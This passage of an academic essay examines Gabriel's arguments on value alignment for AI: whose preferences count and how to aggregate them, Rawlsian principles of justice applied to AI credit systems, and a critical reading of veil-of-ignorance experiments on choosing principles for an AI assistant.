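*Standing* is about whose views count. The pupils will use the assistant, but most are too young to vote in elections. A might win if they could vote on the assistant, and B if only their parents could. When a company trains a system on human feedback, whose views count depends largely on whom it hires. Mishra reports that about half of the people who gave OpenAI feedback were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, probably because labour there was cheap. Nobody had asked them to represent the system's users. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural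 Value Alignment Problem*, adds that the people a system affects most may have the least power to correct it, such as communities where police use predictive software to decide where to patrol.

If each person compares only one pair of answers, nobody can tell an indifferent population from one split into two passionate halves. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person can be enough to distinguish them. A developer who asks for only one, perhaps to save money, cannot give priority to answers with broad appeal, even if the public would have wanted that.

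*Aggregation* means combining the results. Suppose one answer gives each of two people a benefit of 2, while another gives one person 3 and the other 1. Adding the benefits gives 4 for both answers. Multiplying them gives 4 for the first and 3 for the second, which ranks the even distribution higher.

The district could hold a vote on these questions, but it would first have to decide who can vote in it and how to count the votes. Gabriel acknowledges that this threatens a regress. In practice, a school district can stop the regress by using its existing electoral roll and legal procedures, which most residents already accept for other purposes. An AI system that people use all over the world has no such electorate. If states voted as they do in the United Nations General Assembly, Tuvalu, with roughly 10,000 people, would count as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. If individuals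 voted, India and China would together have about a third of the votes. A government's view of which arrangement is fair is likely to depend on its country's population. Baum's objection is therefore much more serious for global principles than for local ones.

### Comparing imperfect rules

Gabriel answers the impossibility results by drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, who doubts that anyone will ever find a perfect way to turn individual views into collective decisions and regards designing rules as an art. Even without a perfect rule, the district can still compare the rules it has.

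| Rule | Result for the five board members | Result for the three groups | A reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | A | No winner | Whoever sets the order may decide |
| Borda count | B | Three-way tie | A reworded option can change the winner |
| Maximal lottery | A | Each policy a third of the time | Similar pupils may get different treatment |
| Random dictatorship | A with a 60 per cent chance, B with 40 | Each policy a third of the time | An extreme view may win the draw |

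The most important fault depends on the decision. Lotteries are better suited to requests for a poem than to questions about contraception, because a pupil who asks about contraception can reasonably expect the same help as her classmates. The Borda count works better for a short, fixed list of policies than for thousands of machine-written answers, many of which are nearly identical.

Discussion can also help, and a system that only adds up preferences gives the groups no chance to persuade one another. This is one reason to prefer Gabriel's democratic version to continuous aggregation. Suppose the members of group 3 listen to the parents in group 2 and decide that, if the assistant must answer, it should mention parents. They now rank C over B over A. The cycle disappears, and B beats each of the other policies by two groups to one. Discussion will not always have this effect, even with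 aids such as AI-written consensus statements.

### Whether majority rule protects minorities

Suppose most families in the district belong to one church, and they vote to have the assistant open every session with that church's prayer. There are only two options, so Arrow's theorem does not apply. The decision forces a religious practice on the other pupils, even though each vote counts equally and most people get the rule they wanted.

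Gabriel appeals to equality and autonomy in his case for voting, but as he uses them, they do not explain what is wrong with this. Rawls would say that freedom of conscience comes first and no majority may vote it away. Gabriel allows developers to combine his three routes, so the district could take a list of rights from human rights doctrine or from the veil of ignorance and vote only on policies that respect them. Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a mathematical version of a similar idea, in which a system maximises total welfare while keeping the harm to any person or group below a limit that somebody still has to set.

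Rights can also conflict with what everyone prefers. In an example from Sen, one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* is available to two men, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If each man may decide what he reads, Prude can refuse the book and Lewd can choose to read it. Lewd then reads it, although both men would prefer Prude to. Sen proved that no rule can work for every combination of preferences, always respect unanimous preferences, and give two people the final say over one private matter each.

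Mishra infers that no AI system trained by democratic feedback can respect everyone's private preferences, and recommends systems aligned more narrowly with particular groups. The theorem supports this conclusion only if the developers put private matters into the collective decision. Nozick replied to Sen that rights limit what a group may decide and are not part of the group's ranking. On this view, each pupil decides whether to pray, and the district votes on what remains. A drawback is that people may sometimes end up with an outcome that everyone likes less than an available alternative.

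This answer works well for the prayer, because protecting the other pupils' freedom takes away only the majority's power to impose its practice. But Waldron would put rights to a vote as well, because citizens disagree about those too. Over the contraception policy, for example, parents may claim a right to guide their children's upbringing, and pupils may claim a right to medical information in private. A list of rights precise enough to settle the matter would have to favour one of these claims before anyone voted.

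## The 2022 essay: principles of justice for AI in major institutions

In 2020 Gabriel described three ways of finding fair principles for AI but guessed only tentatively at their content. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, is more definite about AI that helps to run a society's major institutions, and argues that Rawls's principles of justice apply to it as well as to the institutions themselves.

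Suppose nearly all the banks in a country use one AI system to decide who can borrow and at what interest rate, and they are choosing its replacement from three designs. Design A predicts who will repay from all the data the banks can buy, and charges riskier borrowers more. Design B also counts rent paid on time, which helps people who have never had a loan. Design C does the same and offers small first loans at a capped rate, so that people can build a credit record. On Gabriel's view, the banks may not choose a design solely because it makes them the most money.

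### How AI comes under principles of justice

Political philosophers have often left technology out of their theories. Gabriel notes that *A Theory of Justice* mentions it only three times, and that the parties in the original position don't know how advanced their society's technology is. Karl Marx gave technology a central role, but on one prominent reading, he thought that technology and labour determine a society's economic relations, which explain its morals. Those morals would be a poor basis for judging the technology. Gabriel replies that technology shapes people, but people also decide what to build and adopt, and others can judge those decisions as just or unjust.

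His argument has four steps:

1. The basic structure of a society consists of *sociotechnical systems*, in which people and technology together produce stable ways of doing things.
2. AI increasingly shapes these systems.
3. Rawls gave two grounds for applying principles of justice to a practice, and AI systems in major institutions now meet both.
4. The principles therefore apply to the design, development and use of these AI systems.

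For the second step, Gabriel points to courts that use risk scores to decide on bail and parole, agencies that use algorithms to decide who receives welfare or public housing, and websites that determine which job advertisements people see. He argues that AI changes how such institutions work. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks found that people in marginalised groups have to hand over more data when they claim benefits, and that agencies then use the data to single them out for suspicion. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale argues that a lender who labels someone a risk and charges her more makes her more likely to default, whereas an engineer does not weaken a bridge by examining it.

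Rawls's first ground is *background justice*, the conditions that keep people's agreements free and fair over time. He observed that these conditions can erode even when nobody acts unfairly. For example, banks may charge slightly more in a poor district because more borrowers there default. Each borrower agrees to the terms, but the higher rates cause some shops to close, more people default, and the banks raise their rates again. After twenty years, people in the district may have to accept whatever terms they can get. Taxes and public services exist partly to counteract this. Gabriel argues that algorithms now play a large part in maintaining or undermining background justice, because they use a person's past choices to set her future options.

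The second ground is that these systems profoundly affect people's life chances. Gabriel quotes the legal scholar Rashida Richardson, who reports that governments use them to determine whose food subsidies will end and how much health care a person is entitled to.

This evidence shows that credit scoring matters a great deal to justice, but not that every scoring system must satisfy Rawls's principles on its own. Rawls applied them to the basic structure as a whole, in which taxes can offset some effects of markets. Gabriel sometimes makes the weaker claim that AI should "feed into practices" that are just, which is easier to defend. Under that claim, a regulator can judge a credit system together with the institutions around it.

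### Publicity, liberties and opportunity

Under Rawls's *publicity* condition, citizens must be able to know and accept the grounds on which major institutions work. The banks could not justify design A by saying that it raises their profits, because that is a private goal. They could say that accurate predictions keep borrowing cheap and stop people taking on debts they cannot repay. Gabriel infers that developers and the organisations using their systems must also test the systems before deployment and explain their performance to non-specialists, so that the public can debate them. This might not be enough for a woman whose application the system has refused, since she may not learn why from an account of its overall performance.

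The basic liberties include the protections of the rule of law, which require institutions to apply their rules evenly. The philosopher Tommie Shelby argues that officials violate this requirement when racial prejudice distorts how they enforce rules. Gabriel sees no reason to judge automated bias more leniently. He suggests it may even be worse, because these systems could do better than people.

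Rawls also thought that the list of liberties depends partly on a society's technology. Gabriel therefore suggests adding a right to privacy, which might protect people against invasive surveillance and attempts to manipulate them. Because the liberties take priority over economic gains, this could change which credit system is just. If design C worked by reading customers' private messages, the banks could not use it, however much it helped the poorest borrowers. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) likewise holds that efficiency cannot justify practices that undermine basic rights and liberties. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) considers Rawls's first principle less applicable to algorithms that support hiring decisions or set insurance premiums. That is plausible for the right to vote but less so for privacy, since insurers have an interest in knowing about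 their customers' lives.

An unbiased credit system could still deny people fair equality of opportunity. Two students may be equally able and hard-working, but only one has parents who can guarantee a loan for her training. A system that ignores race and class will still favor her. Gabriel compares this with a debate about American discrimination law. On one view, the law should stop decision-makers from treating people differently because of their race or sex. On the other, it should also reduce the inequality between groups that past discrimination created. Rawls's principle is closer to the second view, so AI systems may have to correct for disadvantages that arose elsewhere.

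Such corrections can conflict with treating people evenly. Suppose the banks approve everyone above a certain score, and 60 per cent of applicants from one ethnic group pass but only 30 per cent from another. To approve 45 per cent of each, the banks would need a lower cut-off for the second group than for the first, so two people with the same score could get different decisions because of their ethnicity. Gabriel acknowledges this tension but does not resolve it.

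Rawls's order of priority seems to favour the single cut-off, because the liberties come before opportunity. But the rule of law requires only that banks apply their rules evenly, whatever those rules are. The banks could count rent payments for every applicant, which might narrow the gap without separate cut-offs. If a gap remained, somebody would still have to decide how much of it to accept. Hinsch, writing about statistical discrimination, adds that, whatever the banks decide, the burdens on individuals must be proportionate and the procedure must be compatible with a just distribution across society.

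### The difference principle and three credit systems

Suppose the country's people fall into three groups of equal size. The figures below are an invented index of the income and wealth that members of each group can expect.

| | Least advantaged | Middle | Most advantaged | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Today | 100 | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| Design A | 90 | 230 | 400 | 240 |
| Design B | 105 | 220 | 350 | 225 |
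| Design C | 115 | 215 | 330 | 220 |

Gabriel derives two tests from the difference principle. A technology fails the minimal test if it makes the worst-off people worse off in absolute terms, whatever its other benefits. A fails this test despite having the highest average. To pass the full test, a system must make the worst-off at least as well off as any alternative design would. B passes the minimal test but fails the full one, because C would give the worst-off another 10 points. The banks must therefore choose C. The principle does not require equal gains, so it allows the richest group to gain 30 points under C while the poorest gains only 15.

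C is required only if there is no better design. If engineers could build one that brought the poorest group to 120, C would fail too. Developers who accept the full test therefore have to keep looking for alternatives, and it is unclear when they may stop. It is also unclear whose position they should improve. Gabriel refers both to the least advantaged member "of that system" and to the most disadvantaged member of society. People without bank accounts belong to the society but not to the credit system, so a design could help the poorest borrowers without helping people who have no account.

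Other theories of justice give different results. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes two alternatives to maximin that engineers could write into a prediction system as constraints. A *sufficientarian* rule requires everyone to reach a minimum. If the minimum is 100, both B and C are acceptable. A *prioritarian* rule gives extra weight to the worst-off, and the result depends on how much. If each point for the poorest group counts three times, A has the highest total with 900, against 890 for C and 885 for B. If it counts four times, C has the highest with 1,005, against 990 each for A and B. The designers would need a reason for choosing one weight over another.

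Gabriel rejects relying on private innovation and later redistribution, which here would mean adopting A and sharing the gains. An economist might prefer that approach. If the government moved 40 points from the most advantaged group to the least advantaged through taxes, the three groups would have 130, 230 and 360, so every group would be better off than under C. Gabriel argues that some chances to reduce inequality exist only while people are designing a system, and that money cannot replace everything people lose. Someone every bank has turned down may have less self-respect than a borrower under C, even if the government sends her a cheque.

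This is a good reason to care about how people get their income as well as how much they have. But it may not be enough to rule out A in a country that would actually make the transfer, because the poorest would have 15 points more than under C. In a country that would not make it, A leaves them at 90. The just design may therefore depend on tax policy, which the developers do not control.

### Is the goal of alignment still an open question?

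Gabriel writes that the appropriate goal of alignment "is not an open question" for AI in the basic structure. Engineers who design a credit system are not free to choose among utilitarian, libertarian and Rawlsian aims, because principles of justice already apply to it. In 2020 he had left the choice of principles to a fair process.

Gabriel can reply that Rawls's principles did come from a fair process, since Rawls derived them from the original position. But that process was hypothetical, and Harsanyi's version of it favours maximising average utility instead of Rawls's principles. A libertarian could also object that C imposes a view of economic justice on her that she rejects. Gabriel's 2020 objection to imposing values would support her complaint if her rejection is reasonable.

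Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, proposes another way to look for impartial principles. Language models learn from the writing of people in many social positions without occupying any of them. Neuman suggests that their judgements might therefore offer a "view from everywhere", an alternative to the veil of ignorance. He warns that a model may merely average the opinions in its training text or repeat the moral language that its developers rewarded. Even if a model reasoned impartially, citizens would need reasons they could examine, as the publicity condition requires.

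One way to narrow Gabriel's claim is to follow Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, which treats the basic liberties as essential to a constitution but does not give the difference principle the same status, partly because citizens can reasonably disagree about whether economic policies are just. If developers followed this approach, even-handed treatment and public explanation would be settled requirements, and voters could choose between B and C.

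Parts of Gabriel's essay fit this narrower reading. He calls for more public discussion of what fair outcomes look like, and presents his arguments as a contribution to a joint inquiry. But he concludes that AI in the basic structure should give the greatest benefit to the worst-off. That conclusion is more convincing as a proposal for citizens to debate than as a requirement for developers to adopt without consulting them.

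### AI outside the major institutions

Gabriel is less certain about search engines and recommendation systems. They influence what people believe and want, so they probably have profound effects, but he finds it harder to say whether they affect background justice. He calls the case for extending the principles to them "somewhat inconclusive". His doubt suggests that a profound effect alone may not be enough for the principles to apply.

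Justice still limits what developers may do outside the basic structure. Rawls did not count the media as part of it, but he thought a just society must organise the media so that citizens have a fair chance to influence politics. Gabriel suggests that developers likewise have *duties of deployment*, which require them to support just institutions and not undermine them. He also draws on the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that citizens have a right to be consulted about technologies that will affect them deeply enough.

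Someone could object that companies and hobbyists would have no room to experiment if they had to justify everything to the public. Gabriel replies that people are freer when society regulates practices that could interfere with their freedom. His reply is more convincing for a search engine that most of a country uses than for a chatbot that a student builds for her friends.

*Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* argues that online platforms need a new theory of justice in communication. Freedom of expression, the principle philosophers would usually turn to, gives little guidance on how a platform should distribute attention among speakers. Rawls's rules for income and offices do not obviously provide that guidance either.

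### Westerstrand's guidelines

Westerstrand (2024), in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, turns Rawls's principles into guidelines for every organisation that provides or uses AI, whether public or private. In outline, they are:

1. An AI system must not threaten anyone's basic liberties.
2. AI must not harm people's opportunities to seek income and wealth. An organisation that uses it for recruitment, performance evaluation or access to education must correct for biased data, explain the results and make sure that the algorithm does not amplify bias. If it cannot, it should not use AI for that purpose.
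3. Any inequalities that AI affects must bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged.

Unlike those in most AI ethics codes, the guidelines are ranked by priority, which gives organisations some help when guidelines conflict. Westerstrand admits that the ranking cannot settle conflicts between liberties. For instance, mass surveillance might protect people from assault but threaten their freedom of thought.

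Westerstrand thinks that current datasets make the second guideline's strict conditions nearly impossible to meet. She doesn't accept the bias of human recruiters as a defence, because they should be fair too and because an AI system can apply the same bias to everyone. But an employer that gives up AI must still choose its staff. If its managers would reject more of the qualified applicants from poor families than the AI would, the guideline reduces the opportunities it is supposed to protect. It would be better to compare the AI with the available alternatives, as Gabriel's full test does.

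Westerstrand also considers a bank whose AI system predicts which borrowers will default. The system fails the third guideline if it mainly benefits shareholders and does nothing for the least advantaged, even if it respects the liberties and corrects for bias. She concedes that it may be impossible to estimate the effects on the least advantaged precisely, and that her guidelines lack measures of success.

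Some researchers have built Rawlsian ideas into software. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) describes a hiring model that does not use applicants' demographic groups during its initial training. The researchers then reveal the groups, identify the third of them for which the model performs worst, and adjust it to improve their results. They compare the first stage to the veil of ignorance and the second to the difference principle. The second comparison is loose, because a model may perform worst for a group that is not poor. Rawls's principle also concerns people's share of goods such as income, and a more accurate prediction can leave that share unchanged or reduce it.

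### Whether private companies fall under the principles

The banks in the example are private companies, and Rawls was unclear about whether companies belong to the basic structure. He included the economy, but *Corporate institutions in a weakened welfare state* (Blanc and Al-Amoudi, 2013) notes that he largely treated corporations as voluntary associations, like universities. Loan agreements also fall under private law. Until recently, nearly everyone thought Rawls's two principles did not cover private law, according to *On Rawlsian Contractualism and the Private Law* (2022).

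Singer (2015) argues in *There Is No Rawlsian Theory of Corporate Governance* that the corporation is not part of the basic structure, and considers this a weakness of Rawls's theory. His position is an example of the *coercive account*, which limits the basic structure to institutions with the legal power to coerce. On this account, parliament must make just laws about lending, and banks must obey them.

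The rival *profound effects account* includes institutions that deeply affect people's lives. Blanc and Al-Amoudi argue that which institutions these are depends partly on facts about each society. A strong welfare state can protect people from much of the harm that companies might do to their prospects. They argue that Western welfare states have declined since the 1970s, so more of what companies do has become a matter of justice, and they want legislators to respond by intervening in companies. By their reasoning, a bank's refusal to lend might matter more in a country with few public benefits than in one with generous support.

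Berkey (2020), in *Rawlsian Institutionalism and Business Ethics*, rejects the assumption that principles of justice bind companies only if they belong to the basic structure. He thinks the reasons for worrying about how companies affect people's economic and social conditions hold whether or not they belong to it. Westerstrand (2025), in *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems*, replies that this risks departing too far from Rawls, who meant his principles for the basic structure. That objection concerns Berkey's reading of Rawls, and he could still be right about what companies owe people.

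Westerstrand would include the providers of influential digital systems in the basic structure. She argues that legal coercion cannot be the test for inclusion, because Rawls included the family, which has no power to make laws. She also doubts that regulation is enough, because the effects of complex systems often become clear only after deployment, and because technology companies lobby legislators.

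The essay's best example is COMPAS, software that American courts have used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that it was more likely to overestimate the risk for Black defendants and to underestimate it for white ones. The company that developed it replied that the software was fair by a different measure. A private firm had therefore chosen which meaning of fairness would inform the courts' decisions.

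This shows that a company can take over a public decision, but not that giving the company responsibility for justice would have helped, since it already thought its measure was fair. Competition is another difficulty, because if one bank adopted design C while the others used A, its rivals might attract its safest customers with lower rates and leave it with the riskier ones. Westerstrand thinks ethics and profit conflict less than people suppose. Part of her evidence is a Deloitte survey in which 89 per cent of executives said their organisation's ethical frameworks and governance structures encouraged innovation. But executives have an interest in saying so, and the survey does not show whether a lender could afford to put the poorest borrowers first.

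A law requiring every bank to use C would remove the competitive disadvantage, and citizens could vote for or against the politicians who passed it. This is a good reason to give the state the main responsibility for choosing the design. The banks would still have duties, such as reporting harms they discover and not lobbying to weaken the law.

### Whether justice is only about distribution

Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, argues that work on algorithmic fairness focuses too much on a limited set of goods, such as rights, opportunities and resources. Such work may change who receives these goods without challenging the hierarchies that disadvantage some people. Design C would bring poor people more income and wealth, but the banks would still grade them and decide which parts of their lives count as evidence of good character.

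Hoffmann also criticises looking at one kind of disadvantage at a time. She draws on the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who studied employment cases brought by Black women in the United States. Courts compared these women with Black men when considering race and with white women when considering sex, so the courts missed discrimination specific to Black women. The test of the three credit systems could lead to a similar mistake. The least advantaged group might reach 115 under C because four-fifths of its members rise to 120 while the remaining fifth, women from one ethnic minority, fall to 95. Regulators could treat these women as the worst-off group, but only if they knew to look for them.

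Rawls's theory can help answer some of this. Hoffmann (2017), in *Beyond distributions and primary goods*, reviewed more than 150 articles and found that most significant uses of Rawls in studies of technology dealt with the unequal distribution of informational goods. She recommended paying more attention to the basic structure and to self-respect, and Gabriel's essay does both. Her later criticism therefore applies more to engineers who only adjust a system's scores than to Gabriel. But he treats self-respect mainly as something institutions distribute, and says little about how the worst-off people could change those institutions.

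Davis and Williams (2026), in *The Injustice of Fairness*, would replace fairness with repair and redress as the aim of algorithmic ethics. Their approach gives history a larger role than the difference principle does, and partly resembles Charles Mills's objection that Rawls theorised an ideal society rather than how to repair an unjust one. In the twentieth century, many American banks refused mortgages in Black neighbourhoods. Under the difference principle, a credit system should help whoever is worst off now. But if lenders owe redress for those refusals, they may owe it to a Black family that is no longer poor, and design C would not provide it.

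## Do people behind a veil choose principles for AI that they later stand by?

The argument from the veil of ignorance depends partly on psychology. Gabriel expected people who did not know their own position to want AI that helps the badly off, and Rawls thought people could keep accepting such a principle once they learned their position. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested both expectations with a game about harvesting trees.

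### The harvesting game

The researchers ran five online studies. They recruited 2,508 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and dropped 407 who failed a short test on the rules, leaving 2,101.

Each participant played in a group of four, and each player harvested trees in a separate field. Some fields were dense with trees and others sparse, and a computer assigned the fields at random. The researchers told participants that a larger harvest would earn them a larger bonus. In four of the studies, they also said that the other three players were people, but all three were bots.

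An AI assistant could harvest trees for any of the players, and each participant chose the principle it would follow. Under the *prioritarian principle*, it would harvest for the players most disadvantaged at the start. Under the *maximising principle*, it would collect as many trees as possible, so it would mostly help players who were already ahead, because harvesting was easier in the dense fields.

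Participants in the control group learned which field they had before choosing a principle, while those behind the veil learned it afterwards. Everyone then saw the results of the harvest and explained their choice in their own words. Finally, participants received a new field at random and said which principle they would want in another round, though no such round took place. In most versions, the session lasted about eleven minutes. The researchers paid everyone the full harvesting bonus of £1.50 at the end, so that nobody lost money by being generous.

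### What people chose

The researchers report the effect of the veil as an *odds ratio*. The odds of a choice are the number of people who make it divided by the number who do not. If 60 people in 100 choose the prioritarian principle, the odds are 60/40, or 1.5. The odds ratio is the odds behind the veil divided by the odds in the control group, so a ratio of 1 means the veil made no difference. If half the control group chose the prioritarian principle, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72 per cent of the people behind the veil chose it.

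| Study | Version of the game | People analysed | Odds ratio for the prioritarian choice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | Basic | 209 | 9.3 | 2.7 to 37.6 |
| 2 | Basic, with a larger sample | 776 | 2.6 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| 3 | Video game played in real time | 707 | 2.2 | 1.2 to 4.0 |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 213 | 4.5 | 1.4 to 16.8 |
| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 196 | No significant effect | |

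In the first four studies, people behind the veil were more likely than controls to choose the prioritarian principle. The size of the effect is much less certain. In study 1, the confidence interval, which is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a moderate effect to a very large one. Studies 2 and 3 deserve the most weight because they were large and the researchers had registered their plans in advance. If half the controls chose the prioritarian principle, the intervals for these two studies would put the share of people behind the veil who chose it between about 55 and 82 per cent.

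Study 3 also makes it less likely that the result depends on how people read a chart. Participants moved a figure around a field for a minute, harvesting trees that grew back after five seconds. They learned what the two principles did from short videos of the assistant at work, whereas participants in the other studies looked at bar charts.

In study 5, the researchers kept the bar charts but removed the descriptions of the principles, and the effect of the veil was no longer significant. They suggest that people need a principle in words before they can reason about it morally. The original wording may also have pushed people towards one answer, since "most disadvantaged" suggests players who deserve help, while "as many trees as possible" doesn't mention anyone who would benefit. The results of study 5 are consistent with both explanations. The study was also too small to show that the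 veil had no effect, since a moderate effect can easily miss significance among 196 people.

DeepMind's own summary, *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), states that the pattern appeared in all five versions of the game, but the published result for study 5 does not support this. Dolan (2023) repeated the claim in a news report, *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the “veil of ignorance”*.

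### Whether they stood by it

Weidinger and colleagues call it *reflective endorsement* when people stand by a principle after learning how it affects them. To measure it, they looked at participants who had gained from their choice of principle in the first round but would lose from the same choice in their new field. For example, a participant with a sparse field may have chosen the prioritarian principle and received the assistant's help. If the computer then gives her a dense field, she has a selfish reason to switch to the maximising principle.

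In studies 1 to 3, people in this position were more likely to keep their principle if they had originally chosen it behind the veil. The odds ratios were 8.6, 3.8 and 3.3. Studies 4 and 5 showed no significant difference. The results of study 2 show who was keeping what:

| Original choice in study 2 | Kept it against their interest, behind the veil | Kept it against their interest, controls |
|---|---:|---:|
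| Prioritarian principle | 66% | 30% |
| Maximising principle | 29% | 33% |

The veil did not make people more likely in general to stand by their choices. About seven in ten of those who chose the maximising principle behind the veil abandoned it when it would have hurt them, roughly the same share as in the control group. Those who chose the prioritarian principle behind the veil were more likely to keep it, though a third of them also gave it up. These two figures for the veil are based on only 96 people in total.

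The comparison may also be flawed because people who chose the prioritarian principle behind the veil may have been more committed to it from the start than the controls who chose it. Nobody behind the veil knew which principle would benefit them. Controls with sparse fields had a selfish reason to choose the prioritarian principle, and many of those who did would probably drop it once they got a better field.

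Suppose 30 in every 100 participants always want to help the worst-off and the other 70 choose whichever principle benefits them. All the controls with sparse fields would choose the prioritarian principle, and 30 per cent of them would keep it after moving to a dense field. Behind the veil, the committed 30 would choose it, and perhaps 15 of the other 70 would choose it to be safe. After moving to a dense field, only the committed 30 of these 45, or two-thirds, would keep it. These invented figures nearly match the 66 and 30 per cent in study 2, even though the veil has not changed anyone's values in this example.

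But the same figures imply that only 45 per cent of people behind the veil would choose the prioritarian principle, compared with 65 per cent of the controls (everyone with a sparse field and 30 per cent of those with a dense one). Weidinger and colleagues found instead that people chose this principle more often behind the veil. Differences in who chose the principle may therefore partly explain why people behind the veil were more likely to stand by it, but they do not easily explain both that result and the higher rate of choosing it.

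Since the second round was hypothetical, participants lost nothing by keeping a principle that put them at a disadvantage. This probably made both groups look more principled than they were, so the figure of 66 per cent is more doubtful than the gap between the groups. In study 3 the researchers excluded 421 of the 707 participants from this test because their harvests had not matched the expected ranking of the fields. This was sensible, since someone with a dense field who played badly might have thought she was the worst-off player and switched principles for that reason. But it also meant that staying in the analysis depended partly on how well a participant played, and it left a much smaller sample.

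People might also find it harder to stick to such a principle outside a game. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, point out that people who agree to redistribution before they know their incomes may resent it later, when they feel they have earned their money and see their tax bills. A participant who got a dense field by luck a few minutes earlier has little reason to feel that way, but a farmer who has worked on a real farm for thirty years may.

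### Reflective endorsement and reflective equilibrium

Weidinger and colleagues present their test as a measure of *reflective equilibrium*, Rawls's term for the result of a longer process. In this process, a person compares general principles with her considered judgements about particular cases, such as the judgement that slavery is wrong. Where they conflict, she revises one or the other until they fit. Ideally, she also considers the main rival theories and the arguments for them.

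The harvesting game involved much less reflection. Participants saw how one principle had worked out, learned that they would have a different field, and chose again between the same two options. They did not discuss objections or apply their principle to other cases. Those who kept their original choice may have thought carefully about fairness, or may just have wanted to look consistent.

Changing one's mind can also be part of reaching reflective equilibrium. A participant might choose the prioritarian principle, see in the bar chart how many more trees the group could have harvested, and decide that the loss was too great. If her new field happened to be dense, the test would count this as a failure to endorse the principle, although she had reflected more than a participant who just repeated their first answer.

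The test is closer to another of Rawls's concerns, whether people can honour an agreement that turns out badly for them. He thought the parties in the original position should not agree to principles they might be unable to keep. Study 2 is useful on this narrower question because most of the people who chose the prioritarian principle behind the veil said they would keep it even if it disadvantaged them.

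### Fairness or caution

People behind the veil may have chosen to help the worst-off because they thought it fair, or because they wanted to protect themselves in case they got a sparse field. The difference matters for AI because someone who turns out to be lucky has less reason to keep a rule she accepted only as insurance.

To find out which reason mattered more, Weidinger and colleagues asked participants about their politics and their attitude to risk. Two raters, who didn't know which participants had been behind the veil, marked the written explanations that mentioned fairness, equality or equity. The researchers measured how well each factor predicted choices behind the veil, on a scale from 0 per cent for no help in predicting to 100 per cent for perfect prediction. In study 1, mentions of fairness scored 51.2 per cent, attitudes to risk 6.5 per cent, and two measures of political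 orientation 2.5 and 1.0 per cent.

The researchers conclude that concern for fairness drives choices behind the veil more than dislike of risk does. But participants explained their choices only after making them and seeing the results. Someone who has just told an assistant to help the worst-off players will naturally call this fair, whatever her motive. And her answers to a questionnaire about risk may be only weakly related to how she plays a game for £1.50. One participant wrote that, not knowing which field was coming, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone." That could express concern for the other players or caution about the participant's own harvest.

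Study 4 gives a reason to take caution seriously as an explanation for these choices. Participants knew that the other players were bots, so the prioritarian principle could benefit a human only if the participant had a poor field. The veil still made them more likely to choose it. Mentions of fairness predicted their choices less well than in study 1, but still better than attitudes to risk did (29.8 per cent against 8.9 per cent). Some participants were probably insuring themselves against a poor field, and others may have treated the bots fairly out of habit.

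Hörisch (2008), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, separated the two motives in an experiment with 167 students at the University of Mannheim. One player, the dictator, had 12 units of money and could give some to another player, the receiver, who got only half of what the dictator gave away. If the dictator kept everything, the dictator ended up with 12 units and the receiver with none. If the dictator gave away 8 units, each player ended up with 4.

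Hörisch used three versions of the dictator game. In the *ordinary* version, students knew they were the dictator. In the *veil* version, they decided how much the dictator would give before they learned which role they had, with an equal chance of either. The *risk* version kept the same decision and odds but had no second player, and nobody received the money for the empty role. If students gave away more in the veil version than in the risk version, the difference had to come from concern for the other person.

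| Average units given away | Dictator game | Risk | Veil |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Men | 0.76 | 2.72 | 2.81 |
| Women | 2.37 | 3.69 | 5.00 |

Both men and women gave up much more behind the veil than when they knew they were the dictator. Caution seems to explain nearly all of this for the men, because they gave up about as much when there was no other player. The women gave up significantly more when their choice would affect another person, so they seem to have cared about equality as well as safety. The published version, *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* (Schildberg-Hörisch, 2010), also concludes that many people have both motives.

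Frignani and Ponti (2012) give caution a larger role, estimating in *Risk versus Social Preferences under the Veil of Ignorance* that dislike of risk is enough to explain what people do behind the veil. Dislike of risk and concern for others may also be hard to separate within one person. *Economics of the community mechanism* describes an experiment by Kameda and colleagues in which people divided money among three others and also chose lotteries for themselves. Those who favored the worst-off recipient often chose the lottery with the highest minimum payoff. Kameda and colleagues suggest that both choices involve imagining oneself in someone else's position or in one's own future position.

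This research supports the claim that concern for fairness affects some people's choices behind the veil, but not the stronger claim that caution matters little.

### What happens when people have more options

Participants in the harvesting game could choose only between helping the worst-off and maximising the total. Earlier experiments offered more options, and their results were less favourable to Rawls.

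In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) asked groups to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income, under conditions designed to resemble the original position. They tested Rawls's predictions that the groups would reach agreement and that they would choose the difference principle. The groups did reach agreement, but most chose to maximise average income as long as nobody fell below a certain minimum. According to Hörisch, no group chose the difference principle.

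A similar rule for the harvesting game would tell the assistant to bring every player up to a basic harvest and then collect as many trees as possible. Participants who wanted this had to choose one of the two principles on offer. Some of the support for the prioritarian principle may have come from people who wanted a safety net but did not care about putting the worst-off first beyond that point. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing such mixed principles, along with equality rules such as spending the same amount of time helping each player. Rawls later accepted that a reasonable liberal theory of justice could replace the difference principle with a guaranteed minimum.

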